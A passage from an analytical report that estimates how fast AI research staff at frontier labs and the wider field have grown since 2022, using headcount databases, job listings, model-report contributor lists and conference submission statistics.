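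A count that misses the same share of people every year can still give the right growth rate. Revelio's two figures imply growth of about 1.3x a year, with a range of 1.26x to 1.40x depending on when in 2023 the first figure dates from. The merger could also distort that rate if former Brain staff took a year or two to change their employer from Google to Google DeepMind on their online profiles.

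Zeki Data, a British firm, produces the estimate closest to research headcount. It uses public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies, counting research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers but not managers, interns or customer-facing staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that by this measure DeepMind had grown 27% a year since 2022, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

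Nolan's article doesn't explain how Zeki treated Google Brain. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers only from 2023, part of the 27% growth came from the merger and the true rate is lower. If it included them from the start, 27% is probably the best available estimate of how fast DeepMind's research staff has grown since ChatGPT's release. There are no equivalent figures for the years before 2022, so it's unclear whether growth accelerated.

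Growth has probably slowed since the merger. Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of the staff left each year, those ratios would mean annual growth of 110% and 10%.

The 12-to-1 ratio may be misleading, though, because the merger happened that quarter, and a database built from public profiles could easily record Brain's researchers as new arrivals at DeepMind. The recent ratio doesn't have this problem. It suggests that DeepMind is now growing more slowly than its average since 2022, unless well over a tenth of its staff leaves each year.

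### Meta

Meta has moved its AI staff between divisions even more often. In 2022 it moved Facebook AI Research (FAIR), its main research group in 2018, into its virtual-reality division. It created a separate group for generative AI products in 2023, and in 2025 it combined FAIR, the product teams and a new group of prominent recruits as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Headcounts for FAIR in 2018 and Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 would cover different kinds of work, so comparing them would not give a meaningful growth rate.

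Meta's total headcount is not a good proxy for its AI research headcount. The company announced about 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Its workforce fell from about 86,500 at the end of 2022 to 67,300 a year later, a 22% drop. The cuts reached some research teams, but Meta was building up its generative AI group during the same months.

The 2025 hiring campaign drew attention for its high pay and, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, pushed up compensation for top AI engineers and executives in general. Yet the famous recruits numbered in the dozens, and in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Press reports put the division at just under 3,000 people afterwards, so it had lost about a sixth of its staff.

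Headcount is also a poor measure of what Meta gained, because a few dozen leading researchers may matter more to its models than the 600 people it let go.

### xAI and the Chinese labs

Elon Musk introduced xAI in July 2023 with a team of 12, including himself, so any growth rate measured from that point will be very large. xAI has also employed many data annotators, who label examples and grade a model's answers but aren't researchers. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators, according to press reports.

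Because xAI had so many annotators, its total headcount can move in the opposite direction from its research headcount. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* noted that xAI hired over a dozen AI researchers and engineers from Meta in 2025, but the departure of 500 annotators would far outweigh these hires in the total. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so a company-wide total would be an even worse measure of its research staff.

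DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose low-cost models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is much smaller. The December 2024 "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" credited around 200 people, including researchers, data annotators and business staff. The list covers contributors, not all staff, but it suggests DeepSeek built a competitive model with a few hundred people at most.

Two other Chinese developers disclosed their headcount when they prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu had about 880 employees in mid-2025, and MiniMax had about 385 that September. These disclosures are better sources than press reports, but a single count per company doesn't show a trend. AI headcount is even harder to track at larger Chinese firms, for the same reason as at Google and Meta. Epoch AI initially left Alibaba out of its company database because too little data was available.

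The existing counts are not enough to tell whether Chinese labs have grown faster than American ones since 2022. If they have, totals based on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind understate the growth in AI researchers worldwide.

### Movement between labs

Staff who move between labs in a fixed group don't change the group's total headcount, so these moves cannot make every lab in the group grow. They can still make growth look faster or more widespread than it is, and researchers have been changing labs often.

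Of the people who left DeepMind's research and engineering staff in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the Zeki figures Nolan reported. At least 60% of these departures therefore did not increase the total number of people in the field. The rest included people who founded companies, such as Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, who left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. A total that covered only the established labs would leave out these founders, although they are still AI researchers.

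An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that the ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. These ratios show the direction of movement but not how many people moved, since 8 to 1 could mean eight people against one or 800 against 100.

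If 1,000 people left DeepMind's research and engineering staff in a year, more than a sixth of its entire 2025 headcount, the quarter who joined Anthropic would number 250. Anthropic added roughly 3,000 employees in the year to September 2026, so DeepMind could have supplied no more than about 8% of them. But if only 1,000 of the 3,000 were researchers, DeepMind's share of the new researchers would be a quarter. Transfers are too small to explain the growth in Anthropic's total headcount, but they could explain a noticeable part of its research growth, especially counting people from OpenAI and Meta.

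Transfers affect growth percentages more when researchers move from a big lab to a small one. If 100 researchers leave a lab of 5,000 for a lab of 500, the first shrinks by 2% and the second grows by 20%. The average of the two growth rates is 9%, although the total number of researchers hasn't changed. If DeepMind replaces the researchers it loses to Anthropic with people new to the field, the field grows by the number of replacements, even though Anthropic hired only existing researchers.

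Some people may also be counted twice, because headcounts for different labs come from different months. Someone who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June could appear in DeepMind's figure for March and Anthropic's for September. DeepMind has also reportedly held some researchers to noncompete agreements of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salary without working. A researcher who has agreed to join a rival could therefore still be on DeepMind's payroll while doing no research for either company.

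Counting everyone at a new company as an addition also overstates growth. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, built a team of 60 for a rival lab, 20 of them from OpenAI. A list of AI companies would show 60 new jobs, but at least 20 of those people already worked at a frontier lab, so the real increase was at most 40, and smaller if others came from DeepMind or Meta.

Zeki's data on ten companies may provide a combined total that doesn't change when staff move between them. Nolan reported that research and engineering "hiring" across the sector had grown 23% a year since 2022. If "hiring" means the number of people employed, the group grew about 1.2x a year, while OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew about 2x and Anthropic's 2.5x. If it means the number of people hired each year, the total could have grown faster or slower than 1.2x.

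## How much of a lab's staff does research

OpenAI had about 500 people in research at the end of 2025, out of more than 3,000 employees. That is at most a sixth of its staff, whereas in 2019 the company did little besides research. Its research headcount has therefore almost certainly grown more slowly than its total headcount. The size of the difference is harder to estimate because labs rarely state how many researchers they employ. Job listings and the credits on model reports help a little, but neither directly measures the research share of staff.

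### Research growth and the research share

If *g* is the annual growth factor of total headcount and the research share of staff goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁ over a year, research headcount grows by

$$g_R = g \times \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 to 2,000 employees in a year, while the share of them in research falls from 50% to 35%. Its research headcount grows from 500 to 700, or by a factor of 2 × 0.35/0.50 = 1.4.

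Of the 1,000 people the lab added, only 200 were researchers. The research share of the new staff was 20%, far below the 35% share of all staff at the end of the year. If *h* is the research share of net additions, the same growth can be written as

$$g_R = 1 + \frac{h}{s_0}(g - 1)$$

which again gives 1 + (0.20/0.50) × 1, or 1.4x. Research keeps pace with the total only if *h* equals the share the lab started with. If *h* is lower, the research share drifts down toward it, but slowly, because the people hired in earlier years are still there.

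A lab that starts selling products will usually have a small share of its staff in research, because sales, support, billing and legal work grows with the number of customers, while training a new model takes about the same amount of research whether a thousand companies use it or a million.

### What the job listings show

The best-known evidence on the mix of roles comes from Denain and Hutcheson's review of the labs' public hiring pages in early March 2026. Over the previous year, go-to-market roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, and were the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

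The research figures are for March 2026 only, so we can't measure how far the research share of openings fell over the year, but we can estimate how much the growth in go-to-market roles would have lowered it. At Anthropic, roles outside go-to-market fell from 83% of openings to 69%. If research had stayed a constant fraction of those roles, its share of all openings would have fallen from about 14% to 12%. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a fall from 8% to 7%. These declines are modest, so most of the shift away from research probably happened earlier, unless research also shrank relative to other technical work.

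Many of the new go-to-market jobs have "engineer" in the title. Roles that help customers use AI, such as Forward Deployed Engineer and AI Success Engineer, rose from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. An estimate of research headcount based on technical staff would include people in these roles if it counted every engineer as technical.

Denain and Hutcheson don't give their rules for sorting the listings, and borderline cases matter when a category is as small as research. For example, OpenAI listed a job for a research engineer to get AI models running on a planned consumer device, which could count as research, based on its title, or just as easily as product development. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its listings, so it had roughly 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research. Moving 20 jobs into the research category would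 raise its share from 7% to 10%, and moving 20 out would lower it to 4%.

Another count shows how much the results can depend on how jobs are classified. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis from around the start of 2026, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to classify the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It put go-to-market at about 40% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above the March figures. The gap is more likely to come from differences in classification, such as the newsletter's inclusion of marketing and partnerships in the category, than from a change in the jobs themselves. The mix may have changed, but a fall of around ten points in a few months is unlikely at companies that were expanding their sales teams.

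The newsletter found only seven research listings at OpenAI, although the company had ten named research teams. It counted jobs in computing infrastructure and scaling separately. Some people in those jobs write the code for large training runs, so they would belong in research headcount as defined here.

#### DeepMind's different mix

The newsletter classified 36% of DeepMind's job openings as research and only 6% as go-to-market. DeepMind doesn't need much of a sales force because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, Google's existing sales organization handles distribution for the Gemini models.

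Total headcount should therefore be a better guide to research growth at DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Part of the reason DeepMind's total headcount has grown more slowly than theirs is that Google employs salespeople outside DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind does hire for products. The newsletter found 20 openings for product roles there, all connected with the Gemini app.

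#### Why openings differ from staff

Even a perfectly sorted list of openings would not give the research share of staff, because openings cover the people a company wants to add, not everyone it employs. In the invented lab above, 20% of new staff did research, compared with 35% of all staff. Likewise, the 7% at OpenAI is a share of openings, so it doesn't measure the share of its employees who do research.

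Job openings are also an imperfect measure of hiring. The number listed on a given day depends on how many the company posts and how long each stays up. Suppose a lab posts ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month and hires one person for each. If research listings stay up for one month and sales listings for three, the lab will have ten research listings and 30 sales listings up at a time, so research will make up 25% of openings but half of hires.

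Some research listings stay up for years, which has the opposite effect. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, recorded 749 openings at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, was first posted 3.2 years earlier. OpenAI may have hired many people through that listing, or it may have been unable to fill the job.

The most sought-after researchers may never apply through a job listing. In the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that everyone knows who is in the pool of top talent. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hand-delivered soup to people he wanted to recruit from OpenAI, and that he had since taken soup to people at Meta himself. Few companies recruit salespeople this way, so listings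 probably understate research hiring relative to sales hiring.

A low research share of openings is also compatible with fast research growth. If 7% of the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add between March and the end of 2026 were researchers, it would gain 245. Whether that is a lot depends on how many it had in March 2026:

| Researchers in March 2026 | Share of 4,500 staff | Researchers after adding 245 | Annual growth factor |
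|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 745 | 1.7x |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1,245 | 1.3x |
| 1,500 | 33% | 1,745 | 1.2x |

So the same hiring plan implies rapid growth or slow growth, depending on a number that the listings can't supply.

Later snapshots suggest that OpenAI's mix of openings didn't change much in the spring. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website, put go-to-market at 29% of OpenAI's listings in May 2026, close to the March figure of 28%. The website's methods are unclear, so the agreement could be partly luck.

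Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its *Leading AI companies* lists the archive as updated on November 25, 2026. Unlike a few snapshots, a daily archive shows when each listing appeared and disappeared, so an analyst could count new research listings per month, correct for how long they stay up, and check whether the research share kept falling after March. The archive would not show how many people were hired through each listing, and it covers only the two labs whose research share has probably changed the most.

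### How many researchers the labs say they have

The most direct figure for any lab is 500 people at OpenAI, from the same interview with Chen, published on December 1, 2025. Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, review the company's roughly 300 research projects every month or two and decide which get computing power. Chen said clear priorities were important "for a company of 500 people". The interviewer then described the 500 as the heart of the research team in an organization of thousands, and Chen agreed.

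Palazzolo and Muppidi's chart of OpenAI's management, *OpenAI* (2025), was last updated five days earlier and put total headcount at more than 3,000. With exactly 3,000 employees, the research share would be 17%. If OpenAI's staff grew steadily between the press counts of November 2023 and March 2026, it had about 3,500 employees when the chart was updated, and the share was 14%.

The total may be older than the date on the chart. Palazzolo's July 2026 update, *OpenAI*, gave roughly 4,500 employees, the same number that the Financial Times had reported in March. Either OpenAI barely grew in those four months, despite planning to add thousands of people, or the chart repeated an earlier figure. If the 3,000 was also out of date, the research share was lower than 17%.

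It is less clear who belongs to the 500. Chen was speaking loosely, since OpenAI as a whole was several times larger. He argued in the interview that a lab shouldn't rank research scientists above engineers, because so much of building a large model is careful engineering, so he probably didn't leave out every research engineer. But he may have left out people who run the computing infrastructure for experiments, or researchers on product teams.

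OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how the company's researchers use coding agents, defines a researcher more broadly, as any member of the research organization. That includes some people who build research infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The report gives agent spending for the median researcher but not the number of researchers. By this definition, the number could be well above 500, even without any hiring since Chen's interview.

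Evidence for the early years is sparse. In March 2019 OpenAI divided its staff of around 100 into capabilities, safety and policy, so almost everyone either did research or worked closely with people who did. A research share of about 80% seems reasonable for that date, allowing for policy staff, managers and office staff.

Chen, who joined in 2018, recalls a lower starting point. When the interviewer guessed that OpenAI had about 50 people at the time, he said it was "much closer to 20". That can't be the total, because OpenAI's tax return listed 52 employees for 2016. He may have been thinking of the people he worked with, or misremembering. If his casual remark is used as the starting point, growth from 20 researchers in mid-2018 to 500 in December 2025 would be about 1.5x a year, compared with 1.3x when starting from 80 in March 2019.

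No comparable figure exists for Anthropic, where shared job titles also make a count from outside harder.

### Names on model reports

When a lab releases a major model, it often publishes a technical report with a list of contributors. These lists come from the labs themselves and go back to before ChatGPT, so they seem promising for measuring research staff over time.

| Developer | Model report | Year | People credited |
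|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | About 400 |
| Google | T5 | 2020 | 9 |
| Google | PaLM | 2022 | 67 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | Over 900 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | About 3,300 |
| Meta | OPT | 2022 | 19 |
| Meta | Llama | 2023 | 14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 2023 | 68 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 2024 | Over 500 |

The contributor lists grew too fast for hiring to be the main reason. Meta credited 14 people for Llama in February 2023 and more than 500, over 35 times as many, for Llama 3 in July 2024. Meta was building up its generative AI group in that period, but the change in the reports' purpose mattered more. Llama was a research paper by a small team, while the Llama 3 report described the basis for products across the company and credited people in many supporting roles.

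OpenAI also changed its credit rules. The GPT-3 report had a conventional list of 31 authors. For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the author list with film-style credits, which named people who had worked on deployment, communications, legal questions and contracts. The number of names grew 2.2x a year between the two reports, while OpenAI's total staff grew about 1.4x a year between 2019 and early 2023.

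The GPT-4 contributor list still helps set an upper limit on the number of researchers at OpenAI. It came out in March 2023, a month after the date of The Information's count of 375 employees, so about three-quarters of the staff, including some who weren't researchers, had contributed to GPT-4 in some way. The list may omit a few researchers who were working on other projects, but OpenAI probably didn't have many more than 300 researchers at that point.

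Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o may be fairer than comparing either with GPT-3, since both of the later models had broad contributor lists. The number of names rose about 1.3x a year between them, much more slowly than OpenAI's total staff. This isn't a reliable measure of how fast OpenAI's research team grew, because a larger lab can work on more models at once. Someone who spent 2024 on OpenAI's first reasoning model, for example, might not have worked on GPT-4o.

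Google's lists are even harder to interpret. The first version of the Gemini 1.0 report credited more than 900 people, and later versions credited more than 1,300 for the same model. The 3,300 names on the Gemini 2.5 report equal almost 60% of DeepMind's headcount in March 2025, but the project also drew on people elsewhere at Google. DeepMind and Google Brain merged between PaLM and Gemini, so some of the increase in names came from two research groups starting to work on one model.

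Combining the contributor lists in model reports doesn't show how many people a lab employs at one date, because a list of everyone ever credited can only get longer, even if the lab is shrinking. LLMpeople's *OpenAI*, a directory built from model reports, connects 324 people with the company, including Amanda Askell, who worked on GPT-3 and is now at Anthropic.

Secrecy also makes research staff harder to count. The GPT-4 report credited hundreds of people but withheld the model's size and training details, so a long list of names doesn't necessarily mean that a lab is open about other things. Anthropic's model reports generally don't list individual contributors. Labs also have a reason to stop naming people, because a list sorted by area of work helps rivals recruit them. If a future report named fewer people, we couldn't tell whether the lab had fewer researchers or had become more cautious.

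### A range for OpenAI and Anthropic

Our estimate of how much OpenAI's research headcount has grown since ChatGPT starts from February 2023, when the company had 375 employees. The GPT-4 credits suggest a maximum of about 300 researchers, or 80% of the staff. Our lower figure of about 190 assumes that half the staff did research. That is plausible because OpenAI was already selling access to its models and had just launched ChatGPT, but no source confirms it.

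The low estimate is growth of 1.2x a year, from 300 researchers to the 500 that Chen gave for the end of 2025. The assumption is that his number covers everyone whose main work is research, including research engineers. Starting from 190 researchers instead of 300 gives 1.4x a year.

The high estimate applies Zeki Data's growth rate for OpenAI's research and engineering staff, about 2.0x a year, to a starting count of 190 researchers. That would give about 1,260 by December 2025, or 36% of a staff of 3,500, which is two and a half times Chen's figure. Both figures can be right only if Chen's excludes most of the people Zeki counts. That is possible, because Zeki includes machine-learning engineers, many of whom may build products.

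The job listings fit the low estimate better. Research roles made up 7% of openings in a single month in 2026. If 7% of the roughly 3,100 people OpenAI added between February 2023 and December 2025 were researchers, it gained about 220 and ended up with between 410 and 520, a range that includes Chen's 500. This isn't strong evidence, since the 7% comes from only one month and research was probably a larger part of hiring in 2023.

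Both estimates for Anthropic assume that 60 of its 85 employees at the start of 2023, about 70%, did research. The low estimate assumes that 12% of the staff added since then do research, matching the research share of openings, which gives about 690 researchers in September 2026. The high estimate assumes that the number of researchers has grown 2.5x a year, Zeki's rate, which gives about 1,900.

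| | Researchers in early 2023 | Researchers at latest date | Latest share of staff | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, low | 300 | 500 | 14% | 1.2x |
| OpenAI, high | 190 | 1,260 | 36% | 2.0x |
| Anthropic, low | 60 | 690 | 13% | 1.9x |
| Anthropic, high | 60 | 1,900 | 36% | 2.5x |

By every estimate, research staff grew more slowly than total headcount, which grew about 2.2x a year at OpenAI and 3.0x at Anthropic. Anthropic's research staff nearly doubled each year even on the low assumptions, mainly because the company started with so few people.

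OpenAI is the only one of the two with an earlier trend to compare against, and the range of estimates is too wide to show whether its research hiring sped up. If it had 80 researchers in March 2019, the low estimate implies that research headcount grew 1.4x a year until February 2023 and 1.2x a year afterwards, while the high estimate implies that growth rose from 1.2x to 2.0x. A higher count for early 2023 makes growth look faster before ChatGPT and slower after it. I put more weight on Chen's figure than on Zeki's because Chen runs the team he was describing. Combined with a count of 190 researchers in 2023, his figure implies a small acceleration, from 1.2x to 1.4x.

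## Authors of AI papers

Submissions to the main machine-learning conferences have grown faster since ChatGPT's release. Combined submissions to two of the largest grew 1.3x a year before the end of 2022 and 1.4x a year afterwards. But most of the extra growth came in the latest year, when AI tools had made papers much easier to write. A broader count of AI publications grew more slowly in 2024 than over the previous decade. Most of these papers come from universities, so they provide little information about frontier labs, which have become more secretive about their work.

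### From papers to people

Papers name their authors, so a database of papers records who was doing research in a given year, even if companies don't disclose their staff numbers. The best way to turn it into a headcount is to count unique authors in each year, so that someone who wrote several papers is counted once.

Counting papers instead gives the wrong answer if people start writing more of them or working in larger teams. Let *P* be the number of papers, *a* the average number of authors per paper and *b* the average number of papers per author. The papers then carry *P* × *a* names in total, and since each person appears *b* times, the number of unique authors is

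$$U = \frac{P \times a}{b}$$

Suppose 1,000 papers have four authors each, and the average author is on two of them. The papers list 4,000 names in total, but only 2,000 different people. If the same 2,000 people write 1,500 papers the next year, still with four authors each, the average author is on three. The number of papers has grown 1.5x with no change in the number of researchers.

A count of papers overstates the growth in researchers when papers per author rise, and understates it when teams get larger. Counting unique authors avoids both errors, but that count rises too fast if papers begin to credit people who would once have gone unnamed, as happened with the contributor lists on model reports. It also rises when established researchers in other fields, such as chemistry or linguistics, start using AI methods.

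The fact sheets from the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and NeurIPS (2025), list submissions, acceptances and attendance but not the number of unique authors. Submissions are the next best measure, as long as we ask how much authors' habits would have to change to explain their growth.

### Submissions to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML

The latest figures come from the fact sheets, and most of the earlier ones come from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. Its NeurIPS count for 2020 matches the one in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The ICLR figures for 2023 and 2024 are less reliable because they come from a forum post by the user root, in *Record-Breaking Submissions*, but that post's figure for 2025 is within 1% of the official count.

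| Year | NeurIPS submitted | NeurIPS accepted | ICLR submitted | ICLR accepted | ICML submitted | ICML accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 1,013 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,427 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 4,955 | 1,575 | – | – |
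| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 7,304 | 2,260 | 9,653 | About 2,600 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 12,107 | 3,260 |
| 2026 | – | – | 19,525 | 5,357 | 24,661 | 6,552 |

(A dash marks a missing figure. The 2018 number for ICLR is the total that the percentages in Paper Copilot's table imply.)

Authors submit their papers months before a conference meets. The deadline for NeurIPS 2022 was in May 2022 and the one for ICLR 2023 was that September, so these are the two conferences' last counts from before ChatGPT. Using them as the dividing line gives the following growth rates:

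| | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submissions | 1.21x (2018 to 2022) | 1.27x (2022 to 2025) |
| NeurIPS acceptances | 1.28x (2018 to 2022) | 1.26x (2022 to 2025) |
| ICLR submissions | 1.37x (2018 to 2023) | 1.58x (2023 to 2026) |
| ICLR acceptances | 1.41x (2017 to 2023) | 1.50x (2023 to 2026) |

The NeurIPS figures show little change in trend. Submissions grew 1.4x a year from 2018 to 2020, stalled for two years and then picked up, returning to about the 2018 to 2020 pace only in 2025, when they grew 1.38x. If the early period starts in 2017, when NeurIPS received 3,240 papers, its growth rate rises to 1.26x and the difference between the early and later periods almost disappears.

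ICLR's speed-up is larger and, as far as we know, doesn't depend on a stall. It still depends on the starting year, because submissions doubled between 2017 and 2018, and starting from 2017's 490 papers gives 1.47x instead of 1.37x. ICLR also first met only in 2013, and a young conference can grow by attracting papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, just as a young lab can grow by hiring from older ones.

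Adding the two conferences together removes the papers that merely moved between them. Pairing each NeurIPS with the ICLR of the following spring puts the deadlines less than six months apart:

| Conferences | Combined submissions | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 and ICLR 2018 | 4,253 | |
| NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023 | 15,366 | 1.29x |
| NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024 | 19,649 | 1.28x |
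| NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 | 27,274 | 1.39x |
| NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 | 41,100 | 1.51x |

Combined submissions grew 1.39x a year in the three years after ChatGPT's release, up from 1.29x a year before the release. Growth was no faster than before in the first of those years, and about 70% of the growth above the old trend came in the third year.

If ChatGPT drew more people into AI research, we would expect a delay before their first papers appeared. Someone who started a PhD in the autumn of 2023 might not submit a first paper until 2024 or 2025. AI tools became good enough to help write papers in the same period, so the timing fits both explanations.

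A modest change in habits could produce the whole speed-up. If teams stayed the same size and the average author was on 24% more papers by the end of the three years than under the earlier trend (for example, about five a year instead of four), the number of authors would have grown at the same rate throughout.

#### ICML's sudden doubling

ICML submissions show the same late surge, though the figures can't be split at the end of 2022. Wikiwand's *International Conference on Machine Learning* lists 1,037 submissions in 2015, and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 9,653 in 2024, which is average growth of 1.28x a year. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 in 2025, 1.25x the 2024 figure. Submissions then doubled to 24,661 in 2026.

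The number of machine-learning researchers can't have doubled in a year, because it takes several years to train one. Either researchers each wrote more papers, or they submitted the same papers more often, or people new to the field began submitting.

Resubmissions from ICLR could explain a good part of ICML's increase in submissions in 2026. Authors can send papers that ICLR rejects to ICML, whose deadline comes soon after ICLR's decisions. About 7,900 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 were not accepted, compared with 14,200 for ICLR 2026. If authors had sent all of these to ICML in both years, ICML would have received 6,300 more resubmissions in 2026 than in 2025, half of its total increase of 12,600. Not every author resubmits, so the real contribution was probably smaller, unless authors also became more likely to resubmit.

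A paper rejected by ICLR can go to NeurIPS in May, where it would count as a new submission. Adding up submissions across conferences therefore overstates the amount of research, and does so more when acceptance rates fall. ICLR accepted 32% of papers in 2025 and 27% in 2026.

Counts of accepted papers rarely include the same paper twice, since a paper normally appears at only one conference, but they depend on how many papers organizers choose to accept. NeurIPS accepted 21% of submissions in 2018 and 26% in 2022. Its acceptances therefore grew faster than its submissions before ChatGPT, which is why their growth didn't speed up afterwards. If a conference capped the number of papers for lack of room, acceptances would stop growing even while the number of researchers rose.

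### Reviewers and attendance

Conferences count individual reviewers and attendees. The number of ICLR reviewers grew 1.18x, from 18,325 in 2025 to 21,674 in 2026, while submissions grew 1.68x. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, also describe exponential growth in submissions to AI conferences and much slower growth in the pool of good reviewers.

Reviewers are a poor sample of researchers because conferences mostly recruit people who have already published. In a fast-growing field, many researchers are too new to qualify, so the number of reviewers lags behind the number of authors. I would treat 1.18x as a low estimate of growth in the number of active authors that year and 1.68x as a high one.

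Attendance at NeurIPS grew from 8,648 in 2018 to 15,390 in 2022 and about 26,400 in 2025. The growth rate barely changed, from 16% a year before ChatGPT to 20% a year after. But attendance is an unreliable measure of the number of researchers, because it includes recruiters, investors and students who haven't written a paper, and it depends heavily on where a conference meets. ICLR's attendance fell 11% in 2026, when it met in Brazil. Three months later, ICML drew nearly 22,800 people in Seoul, up from just over 8,000 in Vancouver the year before.

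The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's institute HAI, follows individual AI researchers using data from Zeki, the firm behind the earlier estimates for DeepMind. Its main finding on movement is that the number of these researchers moving to the United States each year has fallen 89% since 2017. This figure covers moves into one country, so it doesn't show how many researchers there are. Their number could still be growing fast in China or Europe.

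### Papers written with AI

The best evidence on whose papers caused the recent surge in submissions is in ICLR's explanation of its 2027 submission rules. The organizers compared the 2026 author lists with the reviewer list and found that about 20% of papers had no author who was also a reviewer. They wrote that conferences across the field had noticed the same thing, and that such papers accounted for much of the rise in submissions, especially in the last year.

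Removing that 20% would leave about 15,600 submissions in 2026. If ICLR received no such papers in 2025, the rest grew 1.35x, close to the combined trend from before ChatGPT. If the share was already 20% in 2025, the rest grew the full 1.68x. The true figure is in between, and the organizers' account suggests it was well below 1.68x.

Many of these authors may still be researchers. A first-year PhD student whose supervisor works in biology could easily write a good machine-learning paper without a qualified reviewer among the authors. ICLR accepted such papers at about half the rate of papers that had one. Other authors are harder to count as researchers. The organizers complain that AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't understand or check the main claims. If so, AI tools raise the number of unique authors as well as the number of papers, and even a perfect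 count of authors would overstate growth in the number of researchers.

Some newcomers also submitted more than one paper. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer among the authors came from people who had submitted several such papers. But fewer than 0.2% of all authors submitted more than 20 papers, so extremely prolific authors can't explain much of the increase.

Organizers have also found direct signs of AI writing. ICLR (2026) checked the references in submissions and rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications. It doesn't state how many of its 779 rejections for rule violations were for this reason. The position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments instead of new results, began requiring authors to write their papers substantially themselves.

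AI tools explain at most part of the rise since 2018. The ICLR organizers point out that much of the growth came before these tools could contribute substantially to research, and submissions to NeurIPS nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020.

#### Limits on submissions

ICLR responded to the surge by limiting each author to 20 submissions for 2027, of which at most one may have no author eligible to review. These limits are stricter for newcomers than for established researchers. If an author exceeds a limit, the organizers reject the excess papers at random. The second limit matters more for the statistics because it could affect up to 8% of submissions. About 20% of submissions have no reviewer among their authors, and the limit could affect up to 40% of those.

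Limits like these will make future counts harder to compare with past ones. If submissions to ICLR grow more slowly in 2027, the rules may be the reason. The rules could also raise the number of authors per paper, because newcomers now have an incentive to add an established researcher who did little of the work. The organizers say they are watching for such "gift authorships".

### AI publications as a whole

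The three conferences receive only part of the world's AI research. Stanford HAI counts AI publications using OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and a program that identifies AI papers in computer science from their titles and abstracts. The count covers English-language publications, including journal articles, books, conference papers and papers posted online.

By this measure, AI publications grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. The 2024 total was 6.3% higher than the 2023 total, which implies about 243,000 publications in 2023 and average growth of about 9% a year over the decade to 2023. Growth in 2024 was slower than that average, with no sign of a boom in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

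This count and the conference figures conflict less than they appear to, because NeurIPS and ICLR attract people working on the methods behind today's language models, a part of AI that has grown much faster than the rest. Stanford HAI found that publications on generative AI grew sharply even as growth in the overall total slowed. Some of those papers must come from researchers who used to publish on older methods, which adds to the generative AI count without adding to the number of AI researchers.

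The publication count also stops in 2024, before most of the surge in conference submissions. A later edition may show a jump, but the same question about AI writing would apply.

Together, these series are weak evidence that growth sped up across the field. Submissions grew faster than before, but growth in acceptances and attendance at NeurIPS hardly sped up, and the fastest growth came when papers had become a less reliable sign of a researcher's work. The number of AI authors has probably grown at least as fast since 2022 as before, and any speed-up was likely much smaller than the one in OpenAI's total headcount.

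### Papers from companies and frontier labs

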